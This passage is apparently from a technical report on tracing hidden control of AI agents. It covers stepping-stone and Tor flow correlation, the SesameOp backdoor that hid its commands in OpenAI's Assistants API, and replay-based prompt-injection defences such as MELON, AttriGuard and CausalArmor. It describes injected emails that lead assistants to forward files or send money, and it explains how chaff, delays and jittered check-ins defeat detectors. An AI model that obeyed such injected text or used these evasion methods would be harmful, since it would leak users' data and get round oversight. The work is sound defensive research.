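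An intruder can defeat an 80-millisecond window by making the relay hold each packet a little longer. Widening the window to compensate can produce many more false matches. When Zhang and Paxson searched the Berkeley data for hidden chains, requiring only two coincidences in a row, widening the window from 20 to 160 milliseconds raised the number of false matches from 5 to 995.

In 2002 David Donoho and colleagues proposed a method that relies on the intruder's limited patience. Someone typing commands and waiting for replies can tolerate only so much lag, which limits the delay a relay can add. Mathews, Wright and Hopper (2026) note in *Tracing the Chain*, a study of stepping-stone detection with machine learning, that Donoho's group used wavelets, which separate short-term from long-term patterns in traffic. Delays within that limit scramble the short-term patterns but leave the long-term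 ones almost intact.

Suppose, for example, that a stream averages one packet a second, at random moments, and the relay delays each packet by up to five seconds. Second by second, the incoming and outgoing streams may look unrelated. Over ten minutes, about 600 packets enter, and the incoming and outgoing counts can differ only because of packets that arrive in the five seconds before the period starts or in its last five seconds. The counts will therefore usually differ by a few packets at most. For two unrelated streams with the same average rate, the difference would have a standard deviation of about 35 packets.

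Fake packets, called chaff, weaken the correlation more. If the relay adds random packets at the same average rate as the real traffic, the correlation between the ten-minute counts falls from nearly 1 to about 0.71. With nine times as much chaff as real traffic, it falls to 0.32, and the investigator needs a much longer recording to distinguish the pair from a chance match. The method therefore works only if the investigator can observe both sides of the relay, delays are limited, and the relay doesn't add too much traffic.

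### Regular check-ins and the SesameOp backdoor

Much malicious software contacts a command server at intervals to check for instructions instead of keeping a live connection to its controller. To find these check-ins, a defender groups a network's connections by source and destination, measures the time between connections in each group, and looks for groups that are unusually regular. The defender can measure regularity by calculating the coefficient of variation or searching for a dominant frequency. The defender then discards known regular traffic, such as software updates.

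Attackers respond by varying the pause between check-ins. If it varies evenly by up to 20% either way, the coefficient of variation is still only 0.12. If it varies evenly between zero and twice the average, the coefficient rises to 0.58, and the check-ins no longer look especially regular. Agents can also cause false alarms, because a harness that wakes every half hour and contacts its model provider looks just like an infected machine checking in, even if nobody is controlling it.

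Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes a case in which check-ins went to an AI company. In July 2025 the company's incident responders were investigating intruders who had been inside an organisation's network for several months, apparently for espionage. They found a backdoor that received its commands through OpenAI's Assistants interface, a service for building customised AI assistants. The backdoor worked as follows:

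1. It used the attacker's OpenAI account to request the list of assistants there, and read the description of each.
2. If the description was "SLEEP", it fetched a message that set how long to wait before continuing.
3. If the description was "Payload", it fetched a message containing encrypted commands, deleted the message and the assistant from the account, and ran the commands.
4. It posted the encrypted output as a new message and created an assistant labelled "Result", so that the attacker would know where to find it.

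The attackers used the service to pass messages, without involving a language model, and OpenAI disabled the account after Microsoft shared its findings. SesameOp was malware that hid behind an AI service, and the machine it controlled wasn't an AI agent. But it shows that ordinary-looking traffic to an AI provider can carry someone else's commands. Because the controller could reset the pause remotely, a defender couldn't rely on the traffic having regular timing either.

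Microsoft published a search that defenders can run on their own networks. For each program, it counts the connections to OpenAI's API, the days with connections and the machines that made them. This could expose a program that has no reason to contact OpenAI, such as the developer utilities these intruders had loaded with malicious code. It would be much less useful for detecting commands sent to a machine that runs an agent, because such a machine normally contacts a model provider often.

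### Adding a pattern and looking for it downstream

The methods described so far only observe traffic. Zhang and Paxson also suggested delaying a connection by half a second now and then to see whether the delay reappeared elsewhere. In 2003 Xinyuan Wang and Douglas Reeves developed this idea into a watermark, a secret number written into the gaps between packets. A simplified version with invented values works like this:

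1. The investigator chooses a step of 400 milliseconds and a secret string of 24 random bits.
2. Each gap stands for a bit. A gap closest to an even number of steps stands for 0, and one closest to an odd number stands for 1.
3. To write a bit, the investigator holds back the second packet until the gap is an exact number of steps of the right kind. A gap of 1.3 seconds becomes 1.6 seconds (four steps) to write a 0, or 2 seconds (five steps) to write a 1.
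4. On the far side of the suspected relay, the investigator measures the corresponding gaps and reads off the bits. A bit survives if the relay changes its gap by less than 200 milliseconds.

Wang and Reeves also averaged several gaps for each bit, so that random variations would partly cancel out. If each bit of an unrelated stream is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the stream matches all 24 bits by chance about once in 17 million tries. Noise makes a perfect match hard even for a true relay. If the investigator therefore accepts up to three wrong bits, a chance match occurs about once in 7,200 tries.

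The advantage of a watermark is that it is an experiment, like disturbing a system to test its autonomy. A shared news feed or a common timer can make two streams rise and fall together, but it cannot reproduce delays that the investigator chose at random, so if those delays appear downstream, something must have carried them there.

Watermarking is difficult in practice. *Non-blind watermarking of network flows* (2012) lists padding, retransmissions and jitter (small random delays) among the things that alter a stream as it passes through a relay. Some later methods therefore combine the watermark with a record of the stream's natural features. The investigator must also control a point on the path and delay other people's traffic. Mathews and colleagues add that adversaries have found ways to detect and remove watermarks, and that few methods cope with deliberate noise.

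### Learned flow correlation

Since 2018, researchers have trained neural networks to recognise matching streams. Most of this work concerns Tor, a network that about 3 million people use each day to hide who they are communicating with. Tor sends traffic through three relays, so anyone who wants to identify a user has to match a stream entering the network with one leaving it.

DeepCorr, the first widely known system of this kind, used a network that examined two streams at once and scored how likely they were to match. *MUFFLER* (2025), which presents a defence based on shuffling and splitting connections, gives DeepCorr's accuracy as 96%. But comparing 10,000 streams on each side takes 100 million runs of the network, one for each pair. DeepCoFFEA (2022) instead turned each stream separately into lists of numbers and then compared the lists, which takes only 20,000 runs.

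DeepCoFFEA learns from groups of three streams: an anchor a, its true partner p and an unrelated stream n. Training reduces the quantity

L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + α)

where d is the distance between two lists and α is a safety margin. With α = 0.1, a partner at distance 0.3 and an unrelated stream at 0.35 give L = 0.05, so training continues to pull the partner closer and push the other away. L reaches zero once the unrelated stream is at least 0.1 further off than the partner.

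The system also divides each stream into 11 overlapping time windows, and each window votes on whether the pair matches. *Early-MFC* (2025) describes this voting as a way to reduce false positives. If the windows were independent, and an unrelated pair looked alike in 5% of them and a true pair in 90%, requiring nine votes out of 11 would catch 91% of true pairs and pass about one unrelated pair in ten billion. Real windows overlap and share the same irregularities in the traffic, so the actual gain is much smaller.

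Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *InstantCoFFEA*, made the comparison faster by retrieving only the 32 closest candidates for each window and giving closer ones more weight in the vote. With about 200,000 streams on each side, matching took 39 seconds, compared with 573 for DeepCoFFEA. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect system. Precision is the share of reported matches that are right, and recall is the share of true matches that the system reports. In the laboratory setting, where every stream had a partner on the other side, InstantCoFFEA scored 0.96 and DeepCoFFEA 0.94.

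They then simulated what an attacker running about 1% of Tor's capacity would observe in ten minutes. The attacker would record 13,889 streams entering the network and 36,300 leaving it, giving about 504 million possible pairs. Only 352 of these, or one in 1.4 million, would be true matches. InstantCoFFEA's score fell to 0.53 and DeepCoFFEA's to 0.42. Random guessing would score less than 0.000001, so both systems extract much information from the timing and size of packets. But an investigator who wanted to find most true matches would have to accept many false ones. Hong and colleagues conclude that the rarity of true matches is now a bigger obstacle than computing time.

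In the simulation, this attacker would see both ends of only 0.024% of Tor connections. The best-placed single observer, a large internet exchange in Amsterdam, would see both ends of about 13%.

Mathews and colleagues applied a related system, ESPRESSO, to stepping stones. They generated artificial traffic for several ways of relaying a connection. For standard protocols that send data in bursts, the system detected more than 99% of true pairs while wrongly matching one unrelated pair in 1,000. Padding the packets to disguise their size hardly affected its accuracy, but even modest random delays reduced it considerably.

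### A hundred true links among a hundred million pairs

As in Axelsson's intrusion detection example, an error rate of one in 1,000 is far too high for a broad search. Matching streams makes the base-rate problem worse because the number of pairs to compare grows much faster than the number of streams.

For example, take 10,000 people who might be covert operators and 10,000 agents. They form 10⁸ possible pairs, of which 100 are true links. A very good detector finds 90% of true links and wrongly matches only one unrelated pair in 100,000. It reports

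10⁸ × 10⁻⁵ = 1,000 false matches

100 × 0.9 = 90 true matches

so about 8% of its reports are right. For half of them to be right, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 1.1 million.

The same detector is far more useful when the investigator already has a suspect. The table gives the expected number of matches for three searches. In the last search, the investigator is 10% confident, based on other evidence, that a particular person controls a particular agent.

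| Search | Pairs tested | Expected false matches | Expected true matches | Chance that a match is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every person against every agent | 100,000,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| Every person against one agent that has one covert operator | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| One suspect against one agent | 1 | 0.000009 | 0.09 | 99.99% |

Flow correlation is therefore better suited to checking a suspected operator than to finding an unknown one. Retesting the matches on a second recording would also help if the errors were independent. The expected number of false matches would fall from 1,000 to 0.01, while 81 of the 90 true ones would remain. But two machines that matched because they run on the same timer will probably match again the next day.

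### Why an agent makes a poor relay

All these error rates come from machines that forward what they receive. The agent's machine does the same in some cases of hidden control. If a person logs in to it remotely and types a post into its browser, it passes on their keystrokes within milliseconds, so it is an ordinary stepping stone. An investigator who could observe both connections would have a good chance of detecting this.

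An operator who gives the agent an instruction and leaves is much harder to find, mainly because the delay before the agent acts no longer has a useful limit. If a stranger unconnected to the agent sends ten messages a day at random times, the chance that one falls within the 80 milliseconds before a given action is about one in 108,000, so a match would be striking. The chance that at least one falls within the previous eight hours is 96%, so if the agent might take that long to act, the investigator learns almost nothing from finding a message in that window.

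The amounts of incoming and outgoing traffic don't match either. A relay sends out roughly as much as it receives, but an agent may turn a one-line instruction into hundreds of web requests, or a long document into one short email. The agent also exchanges data with its model provider on every turn, whoever or whatever started it. To a detector, most of this traffic would be chaff, although it isn't meant to hide anything.

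Zhang and Paxson distinguished relays from "slaves", machines on which incoming traffic triggers outgoing traffic without passing through. They suggested detecting slaves by looking for a machine that has long been idle and becomes active just after accepting a connection. This might work for an agent that acts only when someone contacts it, but less well for one that wakes every half hour, because it is seldom idle for long.

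Observing both ends may also be impossible. Many operators reach their agents through a chat service, so the agent and the operator each connect to the chat company rather than to each other. The company may carry thousands of conversations at once, and only its records link the two connections. With prompt injection, there may be no second stream to find, because the attacker could have published the web page containing the instructions weeks before the agent read it.

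A packet-level watermark would fail because the harness waits for the whole message before giving the model its text, so the gaps between packets disappear. An investigator working with the chat company could delay whole messages instead. They could toss a coin to decide whether to deliver each instruction at once or hold it for an hour, then check whether the agent's actions shifted accordingly. If an unrelated agent had a 50% chance of fitting the pattern on each message, it would fit on 20 messages in a row about once in a million tries. Instructions such as "do this next Monday" would defeat the test, because an hour's delay would not change when the agent acted.

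### What researchers have tried on agents

Published work on agents has mostly addressed the easier question of whether software or a person is operating a browser. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website that recorded typing, scrolling and mouse movements. Seven browsing agents each completed 1,000 trials of booking a flight, shopping or writing in a forum, and 56 students did the same tasks.

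The agents' pointers jumped to each click, while the students' moved continuously across the page. Some agents pasted text or filled in the field directly, and those that typed left at most a few milliseconds between keys. A classifier using such behaviour identified the seven agents and the students almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.999. It scored 0.82 when it used only technical details of the browser, such as screen size and fonts. Cloudflare's free bot-blocking service fully blocked only one of the seven agents.

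These results may not hold up as well on the open web. When Wang and colleagues trained the behavioural classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding the browser details brought it back to at least 0.93. The classifier could also choose only among the seven agents and humans, so it could not label an agent as unfamiliar. The main test included only about 110 human sessions, so even if the classifier got all of them right, its true rate of mistaking people for agents could still be around 3%.

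This method could help detect hidden control when a person takes over an agent's account. If the account normally fills in forms instantly and one post arrives with human typing and mouse movements, a person probably entered that post. Only the website has the necessary data. The method also doesn't reveal who instructed the software, because an agent pastes text dictated by its operator the same way it pastes its own.

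None of these studies tested flow correlation on a covertly operated agent. The Tor and stepping-stone experiments used ordinary relays, SesameOp controlled ordinary malware, and the 12-second gaps between comments on Moltbook linked accounts to one another but did not identify an operator. Researchers could test whether these methods can trace an agent's operator by using agents whose operators are known. They could start with a person typing live through the agent's machine, then lengthen the delay between instruction and action until the matching fails.

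## Re-running a decision without the suspect input

Matching traffic works poorly on an agent that reads an instruction and acts on it hours later. An investigator who has a full copy of what the agent was working from can use a more direct test called counterfactual replay, running the decision again without the suspect input to see whether the agent still acts. In benchmarks, defences built on this method stop nearly all standard prompt injections. The results are harder to interpret when two inputs favour the same action, when the agent has already copied an instruction into its own notes, or when the agent's actions depend heavily on chance.

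### One decision, run twice

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the day's unread messages. One message, which looks like a note from a supplier, contains a line telling the assistant to forward the file contract.pdf to an outside address. The assistant reads the messages and then proposes a tool call that would forward the file. To test where that call came from, an investigator would take these steps:

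1. Save everything the model had in context at that moment, including the operator's instructions, the user's request, the earlier tool calls and their results, and the list of available tools.
2. Copy this record and change one thing, for example by replacing the supplier's message with a neutral placeholder.
3. Run the same model on the copy, but stop before any tool runs, so that the test does not itself forward the file.
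4. Compare the new tool call with the original one.

If the assistant always forwards the file when the message is present and never does when it is removed, the message caused the forwarding. Because this is an experiment, the second of Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning, a shared timer or news feed cannot explain the difference.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies the same idea to a whole task. Each step consists of a saved context, an action the model draws at random, and the result a tool returns. An investigator can draw the action again, force a different action, replace the tool's result (as in the email test), edit the history or swap the model, and then let the agent continue from there.

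Replay can test only inputs that appear in the saved record. It also requires access to the same model, so the operator or the model provider usually has to run it. Activation patching applies the same idea inside the model by replacing part of its internal state.

### Four ways to change the input

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) hides the user's request and keeps everything the tools returned. Without the request, the assistant's tool calls should disappear if it is working for the user and remain if it is obeying the supplier's email.

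At each step, MELON runs the model a second time on all the tool results so far, replacing the user's task with a neutral one: summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. For the example inbox, the second run would propose forwarding contract.pdf. This matches the assistant's own call, so MELON stops the assistant before it forwards the file. With a harmless inbox, the second run would only produce a summary, so there would be no tool call to match.

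The assistant may finish its summary before it forwards the file, while the second run forwards it immediately. MELON therefore lists every call from the second run and checks each new call by the assistant against that list. It uses embeddings to measure how similar two calls are and ignores the accompanying text. When Zhu and colleagues compared entire responses instead, the success rate of their most effective attack on GPT-4o rose from 0.95% to 17.33%.

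*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse, keeping the user's request and weakening the outside text. A language model rewrites code-like commands as plain sentences and direct instructions as reported ones. The supplier's line might become "The text states that contract.pdf should be forwarded to this address." The sentence keeps the facts but is no longer an instruction to the assistant.

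AttriGuard then runs the current step again with this weaker text. It keeps the assistant's earlier actions unchanged, since two fully separate runs could differ for reasons unrelated to the email. The original call goes ahead only if an equivalent call appears in the second run. If the second run uses the same tool with different details, another language model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task. In the example, the assistant would probably just summarise the emails in the second run, so AttriGuard would block the forwarding call and let the assistant continue.

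An obvious alternative is to give the assistant only the weakened text. He and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1-mini, and the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 67% to 54%. Rewriting can remove details the assistant needs, which does less harm when the rewritten text is used only as a check.

MELON in effect tests whether the outside text is enough to produce the call, while AttriGuard tests whether the call depends on the outside text's instructions. The two can give different results if, for example, the user had also asked the assistant to forward contract.pdf to that address. The assistant would still make the call without the user's request, so MELON would stop it. The assistant would also make the call if the email's instructions were weakened, so AttriGuard would allow it.

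Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, remove the user's request and each piece of outside text in turn, and compare the effects. For any input X, they calculate

support from X = log P(call | full context) − log P(call | context without X)

Suppose the probability of the forwarding call is 0.8 with the full context, 0.7 without the user's request and 0.001 without the supplier's email. The request's support for the call is then ln(0.8/0.7), or 0.13, and the email's is ln(0.8/0.001), or 6.7. CausalArmor flags any outside text that supports the call more than the user's request does, so it flags the email. Operators can make the test stricter by also flagging text whose support falls short of the request's by less than a set margin. Legitimate requests can also trigger such signals, as *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) discusses.

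CausalArmor runs this check only before actions with serious consequences, such as sending or deleting something. When it flags a text, a language model removes the instructions from it, and the assistant tries again. The formula uses probabilities that most commercial models do not provide, so a smaller open model calculates them. The score therefore measures the smaller model's response to the email, and only indirectly the assistant's. Kim and colleagues tested this substitution by checking whether it stopped attacks, and found that models with at least 12 billion parameters worked almost perfectly.

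*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines a run after it ends. It traces outside text through the agent's tool calls and memory, then looks for copied or paraphrased passages in any sensitive action. In the example, the address in the forwarding call matches the one in the email, so no replay is needed.

If NeuroTaint finds no such match, it gives a language model the original history and a version with the suspect text replaced, and has it judge whether the agent would still have made the call. This imitates a replay, but the answer is one model's prediction of what another would do. Shah cites a benchmark on which language models that read transcripts of failed tasks identified the responsible step only about 14% of the time. NeuroTaint's task is easier because it involves one source and one action and needs only a yes or no.

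### How well the four systems work

Three of the four studies used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated assistants for banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack. Each attack case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The table gives results without and then with each defence, averaged over the attack templates in each study.

| System | Benchmark and agent model | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Cost |
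|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 16.1% → 0.2% | 80.4% → 68.0% | 69.1% → 58.8% | About twice the model charges |
| CausalArmor | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2% → 0.5% | 53.6% → 56.3% | 43.8% → 52.7% | 1.3 times the running time, or 1.9 under attack |
| AttriGuard | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 0% | 57.6% → 67.4% | 42.7% → 52.3% | About three times the running time |
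| NeuroTaint | TaintBench, GPT-4.1-mini | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | 0.25 seconds per unit of the run, afterwards |

All three defences nearly eliminated these attacks, but the rows can't be used to rank them fairly. In a test of MELON on Llama 3.3 70B by He and colleagues, an average of 10.5% of attacks succeeded, whereas Zhu and colleagues had reported 1.3% for the same model. The two studies used different sets of attacks, but the gap was even wider for the "important messages" attack that both included (15.2% versus 0.8%). Without any defence, that attack succeeded 22.1% of the time in the first study and 6.2% in the second, so the set-ups differed in some way.

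AttriGuard's perfect score also leaves out some difficult cases. Its evaluation excluded 62 of 944 attack cases because the attacker needed only a written answer, with no tool call, or because the user had told the agent to follow outside instructions. MELON often failed in such cases. Of the 66 attacks it missed across three models, 73% worked through text alone. It also wrongly stopped 9 of 97 harmless tasks, and in all nine the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues consider these genuine security risks, but stopping the tasks still prevents the agent from doing what the user asked.

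If such tasks were equally common in ordinary use and one task in 1,000 contained an attack, only about 1% of MELON's alarms would be for attacks, even if it caught every one. The zero in AttriGuard's row comes from a limited sample. Even if the 882 cases were independent, the true rate could still be about 0.3% with no successes observed, and the cases are not fully independent because they reuse a few templates.

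An agent's usefulness depends partly on what the defence does after an alarm. MELON ends the task, while the other two defences block or clean up the suspect part and let the agent continue. When Kim and colleagues tested MELON on Gemini 2.5 Flash, it stopped about as many attacks as CausalArmor, but the agent completed only 24% of user tasks under attack, compared with 53% with CausalArmor.

The benefit also depends on the model. Gemini 3 Pro resisted most of the AgentDojo attacks without a defence, so CausalArmor could prevent few more, and it lowered task completion from 93% to 87% when there were no attacks. DoomArena is a harder benchmark in which another language model adapts the attack to the conversation. There, 89% of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded without a defence and 4% succeeded with CausalArmor. Attackers who know which defence an agent uses can weaken that defence, so success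 rates for fixed attacks probably understate the danger.

Cai and colleagues built TaintBench to measure whether NeuroTaint can trace influence, not whether it can block attacks. In half of the 400 scenarios, outside text is supposed to influence a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 and wrongly flagged 16 of the others. FIDES, which relies mainly on which tools pass data to which, found 108 and wrongly flagged 106. The step that asks a language model about the altered history accounted for 40 of the influenced scenarios, and NeuroTaint found 37 of those.

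These scores depend on labels that describe what each scenario was designed to cause. When Cai and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.94 to 0.55. They suggest that the stronger model blocked some of the influence before it reached an action. If so, some of the misses counted against NeuroTaint could be cases where there was no influence on an action to detect. A correct detection doesn't necessarily indicate an attack, because users often want outside text to influence what an agent does.

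### Two causes at once

Suppose that two emails in the inbox each tell the assistant to forward contract.pdf, and that either would be enough to make it do so. Removing either one alone changes nothing because the other remains. The action is overdetermined, so a test that removes one email at a time misses both. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this result in *MeClear* for stored memories that cause an agent to fail at a task.

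The opposite problem arises if the assistant needs both emails because one names the file and the other gives the address. Removing either email stops the call, so each appears fully responsible. Adding the two effects would count the same action twice.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, deals with both problems. An input's Shapley value is the average change it makes when the inputs are added one at a time, in every possible order. If either email is enough to produce a 90% chance of forwarding, the first one added raises the chance from 0 to 0.9 and the second adds nothing. If the assistant needs both, the first adds nothing and the second adds 0.9. Each email comes first in one of the two orders, so its Shapley value is 0.45 in both cases.

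| | Either email is enough | Both emails are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of forwarding with neither email | 0 | 0 |
| With only the first | 0.9 | 0 |
| With only the second | 0.9 | 0 |
| With both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Effect of removing one email | 0 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value of each email | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Interaction | −0.9 | +0.9 |

Shapley values thus divide the responsibility evenly but do not show whether one email would have been enough. The interaction in the last row does, and it is calculated as the chance with both emails, minus the chances with each alone, plus the chance with neither. A negative value means the emails can substitute for each other, and a positive one means they work together. Yang and colleagues average this quantity over many combinations of the other inputs.

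Shah tested Shapley values on an artificial process that failed only when two particular steps both went wrong. The method assigned those steps credit of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant step almost none. The total of 0.909 was very close to the correct 0.91. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which three agents all supply the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them doesn't lower the score, so a one-at-a-time test gives none of them credit, while the Shapley value gives each a third of the credit.

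Yang and colleagues planted harmful memories among an agent's records of long conversations, then tried to restore its performance by hiding the memories responsible. When they used Shapley values to identify those memories, they succeeded 82.3% of the time, which was 25.5 percentage points higher than with one-at-a-time removal.

The drawback is the number of runs, since 20 inputs have more than a million combinations. Yang and colleagues instead sample random orders of the inputs and give a formula for the error. To be 95% sure that all 20 estimates are within 0.1 of the true values, an investigator would need about 1,340 orders, or roughly 27,000 runs, even if each combination always gave the same result. This is a worst-case guarantee, and fewer runs would often be enough.

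The investigator can save runs by first removing all the outside text at once. If the call disappears, the investigator can test smaller groups. AttriGuard weakens all the outside text at once and MELON keeps all of it, so both should still work when two emails contain the same instruction. NeuroTaint's language-model check and CausalArmor remove one source at a time and can miss such a pair.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some effects appear only when several texts change together, and they suggest testing groups of texts in future work. They argue that the decisive instruction usually comes from one passage, and they found this pattern in AgentDojo. However, each of their attack templates states the attacker's whole goal in one passage, so their results provide little evidence about instructions that depend on several sources.

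### Instructions that the agent absorbed earlier

An agent can also carry an instruction forward in its own words. Suppose the assistant reads the supplier's email at step 3 and writes in its notes that it must forward contract.pdf before it can finish the summary. It forwards the file at step 9. An investigator who removes the email but keeps the rest of the history fixed will find that the assistant still forwards the file, because the instruction is still in its notes. The email appears to have no effect, even though it led the assistant to write the instruction there.

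Holding the history fixed ensures that the two runs differ only in the email, but the comparison then measures only the email's direct effect on step 9. It misses any effect that came through what the agent wrote between reading the email and step 9.

Kim and colleagues describe a case like this, in which an agent read a landlord's notice containing a planted instruction to send money, supposedly to unlock the full text. The agent accepted the instruction in its written reasoning. Removing the instruction afterwards didn't stop the agent from sending the money, because the reasoning remained. CausalArmor therefore also blanks out the reasoning the agent wrote after reading a flagged text. Without this step, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

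MELON avoids the problem by leaving the agent's own earlier words out of the second run. AttriGuard keeps those words and checks every tool call, but an agent can write a note in its reasoning without calling a tool, so in principle the note could carry the instruction past the check.

Another solution is to remove the email at step 3 and let the assistant redo everything from there. This captures the email's total effect, including its effect through the notes. It requires simulated tools, because the assistant may make requests that it didn't make in the original run, and because it should not send real emails.

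Re-running later steps makes it harder to find the step where the agent went wrong. Suppose the assistant lists the inbox at step 1, decides to forward the file at step 2 and makes the tool call at step 3. Suppose also that redoing step 2 lowers the chance of forwarding from 100% to 30%. Redoing step 1 has the same effect, but only because step 2 then happens again as well. Redoing step 3 changes nothing, since the assistant has already decided.

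Shah solves this by picking the latest step at which a fresh choice still makes a clear difference, which here is step 2. This identifies when the agent committed itself, but not why. The investigator could then replace the texts in the agent's context at that step to find out which one led to the decision.

*AgentSentry* (2026) tries to detect delayed influence while the agent is running. When a tool returns a result, it repeats the decision in original, masked and cleaned-up versions. It also compares the proposed action with a record from earlier steps, and can carry forward evidence about which text was responsible.

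None of this helps if the agent saved the instruction weeks ago and the current record shows only a memory. NeuroTaint labels each saved memory with its source and restores the label when the agent reads the memory again. In the earlier example, where an agent saved an instruction to copy a weekly report to a particular address, the label would identify the web page as the source. This works only if NeuroTaint was already recording when the agent saved the instruction. NeuroTaint found 7 of the 10 influenced scenarios that used the memory system Mem0, its lowest score for any of the 20 agent frameworks in TaintBench.

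*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test, with more than 1,300 agent runs labelled with the main cause of a particular action. The two simple methods it tested, one of which removes components one at a time, performed very differently depending on whether the cause was recent, distant or part of a chain. A language model produced the labels and people reviewed them, so they are careful judgements rather than experimental proof of what caused each action.

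### How many runs a test needs

A language model can make different choices on two runs with the same context. Suppose the assistant forwards the file 90% of the time whether or not the supplier's email is there, perhaps because the user asked it to. In a single run without the email, the assistant has a 10% chance of not forwarding the file. If that happens, an investigator who ran only that test would wrongly blame the email.

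Most services have a setting called temperature, and at 0 the model should always pick the most probable next fragment of text. Shah explains that results can still vary because tiny rounding differences arise when a provider processes different numbers of requests together. He and his colleagues saw occasional variation at temperature 0 and repeated their main tests five times.

Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over a long task. If a harmless call has a 2% chance of failing AttriGuard's check, a task with 18 calls has about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. With Llama 3.3 70B, AttriGuard lowered the completion rate on harmless travel tasks by roughly 20 percentage points. He et al. attribute the drop to the model's unstable behaviour over long tasks, some of which needed up to 18 calls.

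To find out whether an input changes the chance of an action, an investigator should run the decision several times with it and several times without it. Let the call rates be p₁ and p₂. For a test with a 5% false positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), a standard approximation for the number of runs in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

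Suppose the assistant forwards the file 90% of the time with the email and 60% of the time without it. Then

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.24) / 0.09 ≈ 28.7

The investigator therefore needs about 29 runs per condition, or 58 in total. Another common version of the formula gives 32 per condition. Telling 90% from 80% would take nearly 200 runs per condition.

A large effect can be detected with far fewer runs. If the assistant forwards the file in all five runs with the email and in none of the five without it, a split that complete would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Successful injections often have effects this large, which helps explain why defences can work with a single replay. A subtle influence, such as a planted preference for one supplier, would be much easier to miss.

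Testing more inputs also requires more runs per condition, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. An investigator testing ten emails one at a time could keep the overall false positive rate at 5% by using a threshold of 0.5% for each. Distinguishing a 90% rate from a 60% rate would then take about 49 runs per condition, or 539 runs for the ten removals and the original. CausalArmor avoids repeated runs by reading the probabilities directly, but these probabilities apply to one exact wording of the call and come from the smaller model.

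Even unlimited runs might not establish whether the email caused the original call. Suppose there are 100 versions of the decision, each with its own fixed random draws, and the assistant forwards the file in 90 of them with the email present and in 60 without it. The email must have made the difference in at least 30 of the 90, and in at most 40, because only 40 versions fail to forward the file without it. Given that the assistant forwarded the file with the email present, the probability that it would not have done so without the email is therefore between 33% and 44%. Reusing the same random draws in both runs could narrow this range, but Shah notes that the draws are hard to line up once the two contexts differ.

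## The difference between influencing an agent and having authority over it

Re-running a decision can show that an email caused an agent to make a payment, but not whether the sender had the authority to order it. Agents depend on outside text for much of their work, usually harmlessly. An audit from August 2026 found that a defence that treats this dependence as a sign of attack will stop legitimate actions. The main alternative is to record who may decide what and check each action against that record. This works well against many injected instructions, but not against an operator who is entitled to direct an agent and hides their control from the public.

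### Choosing within a grant and expanding it

Authority is the right to decide what an agent does. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines the related terms more narrowly. A person's authority covers the resources they may use and the effects they may produce. A person who gives an agent a task grants it part of that authority, under certain conditions. A permission is one specific operation that the rules allow. An approval is an explicit confirmation by someone entitled to give it, and it permits a sensitive action or expands the grant.

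Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice £50 but doesn't give her account number. The agent looks up the number with a banking tool and makes the transfer. If an investigator replayed the decision without the tool's result, the agent wouldn't make the payment, so the tool influenced it. But the user chose Alice, and the tool only supplied a detail needed to carry out that choice. If the tool's result had contained an instruction to pay Mallory instead, and the agent had followed it, the payment would also have depended on the tool, but nobody with authority would have chosen the recipient.

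Zhou and Zhang describe this as the difference between resolving a choice within a grant of authority and expanding the grant. A trusted directory that identifies Alice as the permitted contact resolves a choice. A request in a document to copy in Bob as well proposes an expansion, which only someone with the right authority can approve.

The amount of information a source provides is a poor guide to whether it only influences an agent or has authority over it. A random eight-digit account number carries about 27 bits (8 × log₂ 10). In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a source says whether a draft is approved for external release. This yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, but it can lead to confidential data leaving a company. Transfer entropy could therefore be much higher for the harmless account number lookup than for the consequential approval decision.

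Security specialists call a program that misuses its authority at someone else's request a confused deputy. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic case of a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory. A user without that permission told it to write debugging output to a billing file there, and the compiler overwrote the file. The user caused the damage through the compiler's authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) analyses prompt injection in the same way, with the attacker initiating the action and the agent carrying it out with the user's authority.

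### An audit that changed only where a value came from

Most tests of defences compare harmless tasks with attacks. The outside text, the proposed action and its authorisation can all change together, so a tester can't tell which change a defence reacted to. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues separated these factors using 24 cases, six each about sending money, sending email, adding a Slack user and adding someone to a calendar event. In one version of each case, the user supplied a required value, such as Alice's account number, and in the other, a legitimate tool supplied the same value. The user's permission, the action and its intended effect stayed the same.

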